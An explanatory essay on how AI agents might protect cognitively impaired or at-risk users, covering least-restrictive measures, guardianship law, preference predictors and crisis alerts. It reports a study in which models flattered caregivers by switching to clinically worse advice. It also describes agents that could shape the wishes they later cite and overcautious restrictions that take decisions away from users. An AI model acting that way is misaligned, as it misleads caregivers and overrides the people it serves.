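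An AI product can have the same imbalance that the act tries to remove. If one button gives an agent access to all of Ruth's mail, accounts and calls, and a narrower grant takes a dozen separate settings, many users will press the button. The company also has a reason to like this design, because an agent with wide access can complete more tasks. A product modelled on the 2017 act would start with permission only to read and explain. Anyone who wanted the agent to hold payments would have to say which payments and why. Anyone who wanted it to control a whole account would have to explain why holding the large payments was not enough. Removing a power should take one step and no explanation. Impact penalties, which AI researchers have proposed to make systems avoid unnecessary side effects, would build a similar restraint into the system itself.

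### A ladder of measures

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied the restrictions and supports that people with cognitive impairment already find in AI health and companionship apps. They interviewed 31 people with mild or moderate impairment. For 14 others, most of them severely impaired, they interviewed a relative or doctor who knew how the person used the technology.

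The study found five kinds of intervention. Systems limited what they would answer, involved relatives or doctors in decisions, asked questions to keep the user thinking, cut conversations short, or displayed risks and offered ways to control them. The study classifies the questions as enabling, because they help the user take part in the decision, and the other four as protective.

Most of these measures can be ranked by how much of the decision they leave to the person. A delay, which was not one of the study's five categories, fits between a warning and a refusal.

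| Measure | What Ruth's agent would do | What Ruth keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Explain a transfer in short sentences | The whole decision |
| Guided questions | Ask what the money is for and what she has left this month | The whole decision, with more effort |
| Warning | Mention that this is her nephew's fifth request this year | The whole decision, after an interruption |
| Delay | Hold the transfer for a day unless she asks to send it now | The decision, and its timing if she acts |
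| Refusal to help | Decline to send the money and tell her so | The decision, if she has another way to pay |
| Approval | Send the money only if the agent or a relative agrees | The right to ask |
| Taking over | Make the decision for her | Little or nothing |

The study has examples of both less and more restrictive measures. A 72-year-old man who had lost his medicine found it after an app asked him whether he had opened a particular drawer the day before. When a 60-year-old man tried to change the time of a reminder, the app required a second person's face scan. One caregiver described clicking through all the steps while the user just followed.

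The order from least to most restrictive is only approximate. A 68-year-old woman stopped what she was doing after a warning she did not fully understand, so the warning affected her much as a refusal would have. Mild measures can also add up. A 66-year-old woman complained that tasks she could have finished alone now involved many steps and other people, and that her chatting time and information were limited. A designer should therefore judge a set of measures as a whole.

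Participants with mild impairment objected most, especially when a system referred them to relatives for decisions they felt able to make. Those with severe impairment seemed to accept the same restrictions, though the evidence for this came largely from their caregivers. Meng and colleagues warn that a lack of complaints may mean the person can no longer recognise or express a problem. The interviews are useful evidence of how such restrictions feel to someone like Ruth, but they don't show how much harm any of the measures prevented, which a designer also needs to know.

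### The formal rule and Ruth's options

The legal test combines a limit on risk with a comparison of rights. For each available measure *m*, let *r*(*m*) be the risk that remains with the measure in place, such as the chance of a large loss within a year. Let the tolerance *t* be the highest acceptable remaining risk. A measure is adequate if *r*(*m*) ≤ *t*.

The comparison covers the rights of everyone affected, counting each person's rights separately. Let *k*ᵢ(*m*) be how much of right *i* remains under measure *m*. Measure *a* beats measure *b* if *k*ᵢ(*a*) ≥ *k*ᵢ(*b*) for every right and *k*ᵢ(*a*) > *k*ᵢ(*b*) for at least one. The rule is to choose an adequate measure that no other adequate measure beats. If several of these measures preserve the same amount of each right, the one that interrupts the person least is preferable.

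When two measures are both adequate, the extra safety of one doesn't count in its favor, so a small gain in safety can't justify a large loss of freedom. If no measure is adequate, the rule doesn't select one, and someone has to find a new measure or accept more risk.

Suppose Ruth's agent has five options, with these invented risks of a large loss over the next year:

| Option | Remaining risk | Adequate at 6%? | Adequate at 4%? |
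|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 30% | No | No |
| A warning | 12% | No | No |
| A 24-hour delay that Ruth can cancel | 5% | Yes | No |
| Agent approval of every transfer | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Blocking the nephew | 4% | Yes | Yes |

At a tolerance of 6 per cent, the delay is less restrictive than both of the other adequate options. Ruth can cancel it and send the money at once, so she keeps the final say over her payments, and her nephew can still call. She would lose that final say if payments needed approval, and blocking would cut off contact with her nephew. The agent should use the delay even though approval would lower the risk by another two percentage points. This assumes that Ruth can find the cancel button and remember what it does. If she can't, the delay restricts her more than the comparison allows for.

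At 4 per cent the delay is no longer adequate, and neither of the two remaining options is better overall. Approval restricts only Ruth, but it affects everything she pays for. Blocking leaves her free to pay everyone else, but she loses the company of a relative, and it also restricts the nephew, who may have done nothing wrong. Ranking the options would mean deciding how much control over her money is worth one relationship. A designer who scored each right would still be making that decision when choosing the scores. Ruth's own preference is a better basis for the choice.

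Looking for narrower measures can also help. Suppose the agent had to approve only transfers above $500, and that this left a risk of 3.5 per cent because small payments rarely add up to a large loss. This is better than requiring approval for every transfer because Ruth keeps control of her everyday spending. The rule still can't rank this option against blocking the nephew, but Ruth would lose much less if she chose it.

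Real estimates would be much rougher than these. Nobody could reliably tell a 5 per cent risk from a 4 per cent one for a single person, yet that difference determines whether Ruth gets a delay or something far more intrusive. Courts handle this kind of doubt by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. An agent's operator should likewise have to show that a delay has failed, or very probably would fail, before requiring approval. Trying the delay for a few months is often the simplest way to find out, unless a single loss would be ruinous.

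### Who sets the tolerance

Lowering the tolerance from 6 to 4 per cent can take away Ruth's control of every transfer, so whoever sets the tolerance has much of the power over her. The period over which the risk is measured also matters. If the risk is 5 per cent every year and each year is independent, the chance of at least one large loss in ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A daughter planning for decades will therefore want stronger measures than her mother, who is thinking about this year.

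Meng and colleagues found that users, particularly those with mild impairment, cared most about their own judgment and dignity, while caregivers emphasised controlling risk. Measures such as family confirmation built the caregivers' priorities into the product. One doctor said that hospitals tend to add human checks because doctors, at least, are accountable. These checks protect patients, but an institution's worries about responsibility can also lower the tolerance.

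The judges in Lake's case similarly disagreed over the same evidence. Burger thought Washington's streets were too dangerous for a disoriented woman. Judge J. Skelly Wright agreed that she needed some care, but thought a poor memory and a few episodes of wandering could not justify confining her full-time.

Ruth should set the tolerance herself while she has the capacity, because she bears both the losses and the restrictions. Meng and colleagues cite dignity of risk, the view that people with cognitive disabilities should be able to make choices and take reasonable risks. Ruth could set her tolerance without using percentages by telling her agent that she can afford to lose $2,000 a year to family but never wants to risk the house. This gives the agent a different tolerance for each kind of harm, which a single percentage cannot do. If she understands the 30 per cent risk and accepts it,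 taking no action is adequate and the agent should leave her payments alone.

Relatives can tell Ruth what worries them, but those who expect to inherit have a financial interest in a low tolerance. A company has a different bias, because it is likely to hear about a large loss that its agent failed to stop and much less likely to hear about a gift that the agent wrongly discouraged. If Ruth can no longer set a tolerance and the people around her disagree, a judge can decide after hearing from them and her.

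Meng and colleagues suggest that systems could adjust their own level of intervention, with advice from clinicians. A system might relax its oversight when a user consistently shows sound judgment on smaller decisions. Recognising sound judgment is difficult, however. If Ruth's agent counted agreement with its advice as sound judgment, it would become stricter whenever she disagreed. Meng and colleagues also recommend letting users mark decisions they feel competent to make. If Ruth marked gifts under $500, the agent could not start holding them without her consent or a decision by someone with authority over her money.

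## Deciding as the person would or in their best interests

Suppose Ruth's dementia has advanced so far that she can no longer weigh a gift against her own needs, and a court has given her niece authority over gifts. Each time the nephew asks for money, the niece can use substituted judgment and do what Ruth would have done, or she can act in what she believes are Ruth's best interests. The two standards may lead to different decisions, because Ruth has been generous all her life and her niece is careful with money.

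### Maine's order of questions

The Maine Legislature's *Duties of guardian for adult*, section 5-313 of the probate code, puts the adult's own choice first. A guardian must make the decision they reasonably believe the adult would make if able. The evidence includes the adult's past and current directions, preferences, opinions, values and actions, as far as the guardian knows them or can reasonably find them out. Years of birthday cheques count as evidence, even if Ruth never explained them. The section governs guardians, who may administer no more than $10,000 of an adult's assets, but putting the adult's choice first also suits the niece's decision.

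A guardian may decide by the adult's best interests only when the guardian cannot reasonably determine what the adult would probably choose, or reasonably believes that choice would "unreasonably harm or endanger" the adult's welfare or their personal or financial interests. Without the word "unreasonably", a guardian could refuse every gift the adult would have made, because each one leaves the adult with less. But the statute doesn't say how much harm is unreasonable, so a cautious guardian can still impose their own views.

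Even under the best-interests test, the guardian takes some account of what the adult cares about. The guardian considers information from professionals and from people who have shown enough interest in the adult's welfare. The guardian also considers anything else the adult would have considered, and whatever a reasonable person in the adult's circumstances would consider, "including consequences for others". The niece may therefore consider the nephew's unpaid rent, because a reasonable aunt in Ruth's circumstances would, but her duty is still to Ruth.

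### England's single test

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires every decision made on behalf of someone who lacks capacity to be in their best interests, a term that the Act deliberately leaves undefined, according to its official notes. The decision-maker must consider whether and when the person is likely to regain capacity, their beliefs and values, and their past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything they wrote while they had capacity. Where practicable and appropriate, the decision-maker also consults carers, any attorney or court-appointed deputy, and anyone the person has named.

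The Act doesn't rank these factors. Suppose a man gave a tenth of his income to his church for 40 years and then lost capacity. In Maine, his guardian would assume that the gifts should continue and would need to find unreasonable harm before stopping them. An English decision-maker would weigh the habit against his heating bills and comfort, and might reasonably halve the gifts even if he could just about afford them.

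The English test adapts more easily to someone whose wishes have changed, because the person's present feelings count in their own right, not only as evidence of what they would choose. It is also harder to check, since almost any outcome can be presented as the result of careful weighing. Maine's order suits an AI system that helps a guardian, because the system can record the evidence it found of the adult's choice and any harm that led the guardian to depart from that choice.

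### The objection from Article 12

Both laws allow another person's decision to replace the adult's. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) rejects this. The comment interprets Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which guarantees equal recognition before the law. The Committee distinguishes legal capacity, the power to hold and exercise rights, from mental capacity, the decision-making skills that vary from person to person. It holds that poor decision-making skills never justify taking away legal capacity. It also objects to functional tests of capacity, arguing that states apply them discriminatorily to disabled people and that the tests presume to measure the inner workings of a mind.

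The Committee wants states to replace guardianship with supported decision-making, not just offer support alongside it. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the decision should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than the person's best interests.

The original text listed three features of the systems it opposed, joined by "and": the person loses legal capacity, even for a single decision; someone else can appoint a substitute decision-maker against the person's will; and the substitute decides by the person's objective best interests. A defender of Maine's law could have argued that it lacks the third feature because its guardians start from the adult's own choice. The Committee's *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018) changed "and" to "or", which removes that defence. Extracts published by the International Disability Alliance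 (2025) show that the Committee still objects to such systems. For example, it criticised Finland for the large number of disabled people under guardianship there despite reforms.

The objection is persuasive against Maine's harm exception. A capable adult is allowed to ruin herself by giving too much away, but a guardian can stop an adult under guardianship from doing so even when everyone agrees she would have chosen to.

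This argument is less persuasive when nobody knows what the person wants. Someone in a coma can't choose a treatment, however much support they get. If they left no instructions, another person has to decide, and calling the decision an interpretation doesn't remove the decision-maker's influence over it. Paul Skowron of York Law School notes that the Committee has given little guidance on its new standard, and argues against treating the "best" interpretation as simply the true one. If it were, whoever predicted the person's wishes most accurately would have the best claim to interpret them, and that could one day be an AI system.

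Wishes can also conflict. A woman may write at 70 that she never wants to leave her home, then at 80 ask every evening to go somewhere with other people. The Committee would let her state in an advance directive when it takes effect and when it lapses, but this helps only if she did so. Otherwise the phrase "will and preferences" doesn't make clear which wish to follow. A good interpreter would ask what she disliked about leaving, and might find that a day centre satisfies both wishes.

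An abuser can create a person's wishes as well as override them. If a son threatens to stop visiting unless his mother gives him her car, she may sincerely ask to give it to him. The Committee lists fear, aggression, threat, deception and manipulation as signs of undue influence, but says that protection must also respect the right to take risks and make mistakes. A protector can often do both by first reducing the pressure, for example by talking to the mother over several days while her son is away. If she still wants to give him the car, the protector has much better evidence of her will. If the pressure continues, someone may have to disregard what she says. A court can supervise that decision more easily if the law openly treats it as overruling her.

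A protective AI can almost always follow the Committee's approach, because it rarely has authority to decide for the person. It can explain the choice, ask what the person wants and act on the answer.

### How well people predict each other's choices

Substituted judgment depends on somebody knowing what the person would choose. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies of how often surrogates, the people who would decide for a patient, correctly predict the patient's choice. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate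 than the legally assigned next of kin. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, the same body of research found 79 per cent accuracy for scenarios involving the patient's current health but only 58 per cent for dementia.

Shalowitz and colleagues found that talking beforehand made no difference to surrogates' accuracy. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. Surrogates may therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate.

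Studies of dementia are more encouraging. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 articles and found a median agreement of 71 per cent, with a range from 33 to 100. Both extremes appear in one experiment with 14 pairs, where all the surrogates who watched a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. In a study of 300 pairs, surrogates were also more accurate when the patient had discussed end-of-life care with them in detail. Vivid or detailed conversations may therefore improve surrogates' accuracy even when brief ones do not.

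Raw agreement can make surrogates look better informed than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, and 96 per cent of the pairs agreed. But 97.5 per cent of patients wanted the drug, and surrogates predicted a yes equally often. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, a measure called kappa corrects for this:

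κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₑ = 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951, so κ is about 0.18. A κ of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. Five patients refused the drug, and only one of their surrogates predicted the refusal. Substituted judgment matters most for people with unusual wishes like these.

These results concern hypothetical medical treatment, and a niece who has watched Ruth handle money for decades may be better at predicting what gifts Ruth would make. But the niece may not be trying to predict Ruth's choices at all. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

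An AI adviser might not correct her. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on cases in which a caregiver asked for advice about someone else. When the caregiver pressed for a clinically worse option, the models switched from appropriate to inappropriate advice 10 to 51 percentage points more often than in neutral conversations. In 112 matched cases involving older adults, the effect was similar whether the patient or an adult child expressed the preference. The models also often failed to ask what the patient wanted. If Ruth's niece told such an adviser that gifts to the nephew should stop, it might well agree without asking what Ruth wanted.

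### Predicting preferences with AI

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a crude rule, based on public opinion, that people want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and surrogates in 78.4 per cent, although the rule used no information about the individual patient.

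Later researchers built predictors with machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. Its models were up to 70.6 per cent accurate, and more accurate than the participants' partners.

Many people would object to having their treatment decided by what similar people want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system called a P4 to meet that objection. Developers would fine-tune a language model (train it further) on one person's emails, health records, questionnaires and other material so that it could predict that person's choices. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*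 (2026), Earp and colleagues say they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They argue that even a P4 no more accurate than relatives could ease relatives' burden and help patients who have nobody to decide for them. They would generally use it alongside human decision-makers.

Marchegiani (2026) replies in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the model is unnecessary when someone's messages show what they would want, because the family can read the messages. When the messages don't show this, the model fills the gap with patterns from the general population, in a style that may resemble the person's own. Marchegiani would instead have AI search the person's records and show the relevant statements word for word, with their dates and sources.

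Experiments by Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, support that worry. They divide a person's answer to a question into four parts:

answer = average answer + person's general tendency + person's view on this question + noise

For Ruth, these might be how willing most people are to help a nephew, how generous she is in general, how she feels about this nephew, and her mood that day. In a survey that asked people the same questions twice, a language model with a detailed profile of each person recovered only about a tenth of the third part, the stable view specific to that question. The person's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent. Both models tested recovered less after fine-tuning. The questions were not about medical treatment, and the fine-tuning didn't create a separate model for each person, so the results don't rule out a P4, but they are a strong reason to ask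 Ruth now and keep her answers.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, argues that wrongly recommending against resuscitation is worse than wrongly recommending it, because death is irreversible. Let *p* be the probability that a patient wants treatment, *W* the harm of wrongly withholding it and *T* the harm of wrongly giving it. Withholding has the lower expected harm only if *pW* < (1 − *p*)*T*, or *p* < *T* / (*W* + *T*). If *W* is nine times *T*, treatment should go ahead unless *p* is below 10 per cent.

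Ahmad adds that medical records often document the wishes of marginalised patients poorly. In the US, Black patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model could learn to use race as a proxy for preference, but forcing equal rates on both groups could override real differences. Ahmad therefore wants patients' families and clinicians to be able to challenge a recommendation.

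Relatives seem to want something similar. Of 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (2026) also argues that the legitimacy of AI in care planning depends more on clarity about who makes the final decision than on the AI's predictions.

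### When an AI shapes the wishes it cites

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people in Singapore to train an AI agent to speak for them in future medical decisions. Each participant entered their values, read five scenarios and decided whether they would want CPR in each. The agent recommended an answer and explained its reasoning only after the participant had decided. Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 per cent.

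The agent had matched participants' original choices in only 56 cases, about 75 per cent. In the other nine, participants had first chosen the opposite and then accepted the agent's recommendation. They may have found good reasons in its explanation or deferred to a fluent argument on a difficult subject. Either way, those nine agreements are not evidence that the agent could predict what they wanted.

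The same thing could happen to Ruth over several years. Suppose her agent mentions the nephew's previous requests whenever he asks for money, and she gradually starts to say that he asks too often. If the niece later wants to know how Ruth felt about him, the agent can produce dozens of remarks in which Ruth doubted him, all made just after its reminders. Relatives influence each other too, but an agent may talk to Ruth every day, keep the only record of those conversations and later interpret it for someone else.

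An agent can reduce this risk by asking what Ruth wants before it gives advice and recording her answer in her own words. If she then changes her mind, it should keep a record of both answers and the advice it gave in between. The niece should give extra weight to what Ruth told friends or wrote before she had the agent. Ruth's later view can still be valid, since people often change their minds for good reasons after hearing advice.

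### When old data replaces the present wish

A system may treat a person's outdated values as their current preferences, which Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error. The risk is serious because preferences can change quickly. In the study by Sim and colleagues, nine of the 15 participants revised at least one stated preference within a single session as they encountered new scenarios.

Ahmad recommends dating each statement and updating the record as the person's views change. Fine-tuning makes this harder because, as Marchegiani points out, it removes information about when someone said something, to whom, and whether they were joking. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives also rely on old memories, and that a P4 could include data from recent weeks when relatives had not been in touch.

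More recent data would not settle which of a person's wishes should count. A P4 is meant to predict what the person wanted when they were last able to decide, but Earp and colleagues accept that present attitudes may also deserve consideration. Maine and England both require decision-makers to consider current wishes, so even a perfect prediction of what Ruth wanted five years ago would be incomplete. Her latest message may not be the best guide either, because she may have written it while confused or with her nephew beside her. An agent should show the niece both Ruth's earlier wishes and her latest message, with the date and circumstances of each, and someone should ask Ruth again.

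### Ruth's wish to help her nephew

The nephew asks for $150 a month. At the niece's request, the agent finds 20 years of cheques to him and a letter Ruth wrote to a friend before her diagnosis, saying she would rather he had the money while she was alive to see him enjoy it. The agent also has the limits Ruth set while she had capacity, which allow losses to family of up to $2,000 a year but no risk to the house. When asked today, Ruth smiles and says he should have it.

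The payments come to $1,800 a year, and Ruth's pension covers them after her bills. Under Maine's standard the niece should approve them, because a gift Ruth can afford and would have made does her no unreasonable harm. This holds even if the niece thinks Ruth would do better to spend the money on taxis or a holiday. An English decision-maker would probably approve them too, since nothing in Ruth's circumstances weighs heavily against her wishes.

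If the nephew again asks for $80,000 borrowed against the house, the niece can refuse without having to judge Ruth's best interests, because Ruth said she would never risk the house. Ruth's cheerful agreement today carries less weight because she still cannot say what would happen if the repayments stopped. Refusing is also safer, because the niece can reconsider the loan next month, whereas Ruth might never get the house back if she lost it.

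The decision is harder if the nephew loses his job and needs $400 a month for rent. That is $4,800 a year, well above Ruth's old limit of $2,000, but she set the limit when he was earning, and she now says repeatedly that he must not lose his flat. The niece should ask her again on different days when he isn't there, and find out whether he has threatened to stop visiting. If Ruth's answer stays the same and her savings can cover the rent, the niece could reasonably conclude that Ruth would have made an exception, pay the rent for three months, and then review the decision. A model trained only on Ruth's old messages might have applied the old limit, and one trained to agree with the niece might have produced a reason to refuse.

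## Alerting relatives, chosen contacts or the police

A niece with authority over Ruth's gifts can ask the agent for Ruth's old letters. An alert goes further, because the agent sends private information about Ruth to someone who hasn't asked for it and may have no authority over her. An alert is also hard to undo. An agent that holds a payment by mistake can release it the next day, but it can't take back a message telling a friend that Ruth may be suicidal.

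An alert can protect the user, for example by telling a friend that the user is talking about suicide, or protect other people from the user, for example by reporting a threat of violence to the police. Users can agree in advance to alerts for their own protection, but a threatened stranger's safety can't depend on the consent of the person making the threat. Reports that protect other people therefore need a justification outside the duty to the user.

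### Trusted Contact from nomination to removal

Trusted Contact lets a ChatGPT user choose in advance an adult who may hear about a crisis. The adult receives an invitation explaining the role and must accept it before the feature works. If they decline, the user can ask someone else.

When OpenAI's automated systems detect a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation, so the user has a chance to speak to that person first. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) cites a study of therapists who had to warn others about a patient's threats. Therapists who discussed the warning with the patient beforehand reported that it had helped their relationship or made no difference, while warnings without discussion had damaged it. The therapists were judging their own work, and the threats were against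 other people, but the result still favours telling the user first.

If the human reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short email, text or in-app message with a request to check in and a link to expert guidance. It contains no chat details, which a friend doesn't need in order to call. A transcript might help the friend judge how urgent the situation is, but it would also expose everything else the user had said, perhaps including complaints about the friend.

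The contact can withdraw, and the user can remove them. OpenAI mentions no waiting period, so someone who sees the warning might remove the contact before the reviewers finish. Some users might want a one-day delay on removals, which they could choose while well. A compulsory delay would be a mistake, because a user may have just discovered that the contact is violent.

Few people may know that ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature exists. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), ChatGPT had never told the reporter, the reporter's editor or several other users about it, and a colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it. When she asked about it, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. The feature did not work in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

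Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity, told NPR that focus group participants who had lived with suicidal thoughts wanted to be able to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But they already belonged to peer support groups and knew the value of talking to someone. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that a chatbot's suggestion would persuade people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, since people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden.

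### Alerts to parents

Trusted Contact extends an older feature that alerts parents or guardians to signs of acute distress in a teenager's linked account. The older feature alerts them even if the teenager would have chosen someone else. This is a reasonable default because parents are responsible for their children and can take them to a doctor, and a 14-year-old may not know another adult to name.

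Alerting a parent can harm a child when the parent is part of the problem. If a girl is in distress because her father hits her, an alert could lead him to punish her for talking and to start checking her phone. A boy who has told only ChatGPT that he is gay could lose his home if an alert leads his parents to demand to know what is wrong. Leaving the transcript out of the alert reduces this risk, but a parent can still insist on reading the chats.

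Indirect evidence suggests that confidentiality matters more to teenagers than to adults. Edwards (2013), in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, studied US state laws that require therapists to break confidentiality when a patient credibly threatens someone else's life. He estimated that teenage suicides were about 9 per cent higher in states with these laws, and found no such effect among adults. The laws concern threats to other people, so the result doesn't show what parental alerts do. It does give companies a reason to measure how those alerts affect teenagers, including whether teenagers stop talking about their distress.

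A company could let teenagers name an adult other than a parent, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and have reviewers write to that adult when the conversation suggests that a parent is the cause of the problem. Reporting a suspected abuser to the authorities goes further, because it is an action against someone other than the user.

A chatbot can also suggest a helpline, which reveals nothing to anyone and should come before an alert. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reports that in tests by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for children, ChatGPT's teen version did not consistently direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

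### How many alarms would be right

OpenAI has estimated that each week 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, that is about 1.35 million people, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to have published error rates for its detector, so the accuracy figures below are assumptions.

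A detector's sensitivity is the share of at-risk users it flags. Its specificity is the share of other users it correctly leaves alone. If *π* is the share of users at risk, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then the share of alarms that are right is:

*sπ* / (*sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*))

Suppose that 1,500 of a million users, or 0.15 per cent, are at serious risk, and that the detector has 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity. It flags 1,350 of the 1,500, but also 1 per cent of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. Only about 12 per cent of the alarms are correct. Now suppose human reviewers pass on 95 per cent of the true alarms and 10 per cent of the false ones.

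| System | True alarms | False alarms | Share right | At-risk users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 |
| Detector and review | about 1,283 | about 999 | 56% | about 217 |
| 99.9% specificity and review | about 1,283 | about 100 | 93% | about 217 |

Review removes nine in ten of the false alarms, but it also stops alerts about 67 people who were at risk. With 900 million users, the same detector would produce about 10.2 million alarms a week, and checking them at ten minutes each would take about 42,500 full-time reviewers. OpenAI's team is small, so presumably few users have enrolled, the real detector is much more selective than this one, or both.

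The 0.15 per cent figure counts people who express a plan or intent, and many of them will never act on it. Even a correct alarm may therefore concern someone who is in no immediate danger.

Whether 56 per cent is good enough depends on what happens after a false alarm. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is correct, *B* the benefit of alerting someone about a user who is at risk, and *C* the harm of alerting them about a user who isn't. An alert does more good than harm on average if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*). A mistaken text to a chosen friend may cause an awkward phone call. If the benefit of a correct text is 20 times that harm, the alert is worth sending whenever *p* is above about 5 per cent. A mistaken police visit can frighten or injure the user. If the benefit of a correct visit is only three times the harm of a mistaken one, *p* must be above 25 per cent.

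False alarms also make later correct alarms less useful. A friend who has called after three alerts and found nothing wrong may wait until morning to call after a fourth.

### Missed cases

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. She had spent months confiding in ChatGPT, which played a therapist called Harry. Her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. NPR read the chat log of nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT recommended the US crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone intending suicide needs to be connected to a person trained to assess the risk and arrange care.

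Rottenberg's mother believes ChatGPT kept her daughter from opening up to other people. If she is right, an alert might have ended a silence that was harming her daughter. But Rottenberg may have talked to ChatGPT because nobody else would know what she said, and someone who expects an alert may say less. Trusted Contact did not exist while Rottenberg was alive, and it could have alerted someone only if she had already named a contact.

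Enrolment may matter more than the quality of the detector. If only 5 per cent of at-risk users have a contact, the system in the example reaches about 64 of the 1,500. Raising the detector's sensitivity from 90 to 99 per cent would increase that to about 71, while raising enrolment to 20 per cent would increase it to about 257. Wilcox said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Asking at sign-up would do that, and users could still say no.

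As with Ruth's payments, a company is likely to hear more about missed harms than about needless interventions, so it may favour sending more alerts without consent. To weigh both errors, it would have to ask contacts what they found after an alert and ask users whether the alert had helped.

Ruth could choose different people for different problems, such as an old friend for worries about her mood and her niece for falls. If she tells her agent that she sees no point in going on, it should give her a helpline number, tell her that it may contact her friend, and do so if the concern remains serious. It should not also tell the niece, whose authority over gifts doesn't entitle her to know Ruth's private thoughts. If Ruth seems to be in immediate danger and the agent can't reach the friend, it should call the emergency services. Because Ruth's memory is failing, the agent should also remind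 her every few months whom she has named and ask whether she still wants them.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before killing herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without referring her to the police.

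O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system had flagged the account, and human reviewers had considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. According to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, about a dozen employees looked at the posts, which described scenarios involving gun violence. British Columbia is now suing OpenAI and claims that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

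The ban enforced OpenAI's rules but did not alert anyone outside the company to the danger. It also did not end Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT, because she had a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

OpenAI has since made referrals easier. O'Leary says it began revising its criteria several months before the letter. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and reviewers can refer a user who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. The company also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds its automated systems use. Estimating how many harmless people a rule would report is much harder than writing one that would have caught a known attacker.

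Van Rootselaar may have needed protection herself. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had recommended professional help to her more than 500 times and refused her requests more than 1,800 times. A message to a relative might have helped her. A police referral would have been meant to protect the people she went on to shoot, and it could have led to a search, an arrest or a violent encounter. Even when such a referral is justified, a company should not describe it as care for the user.

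### The duty therapists owe to other people

In the 1970s, American courts had to decide what therapists should do when a patient threatens someone. Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, told his therapist that he wanted to get a gun and kill Tatiana Tarasoff, a woman he was infatuated with. The therapist told the campus police but did not warn Tarasoff, and neither did the police. Poddar broke off contact with the therapist and killed Tarasoff two months later.

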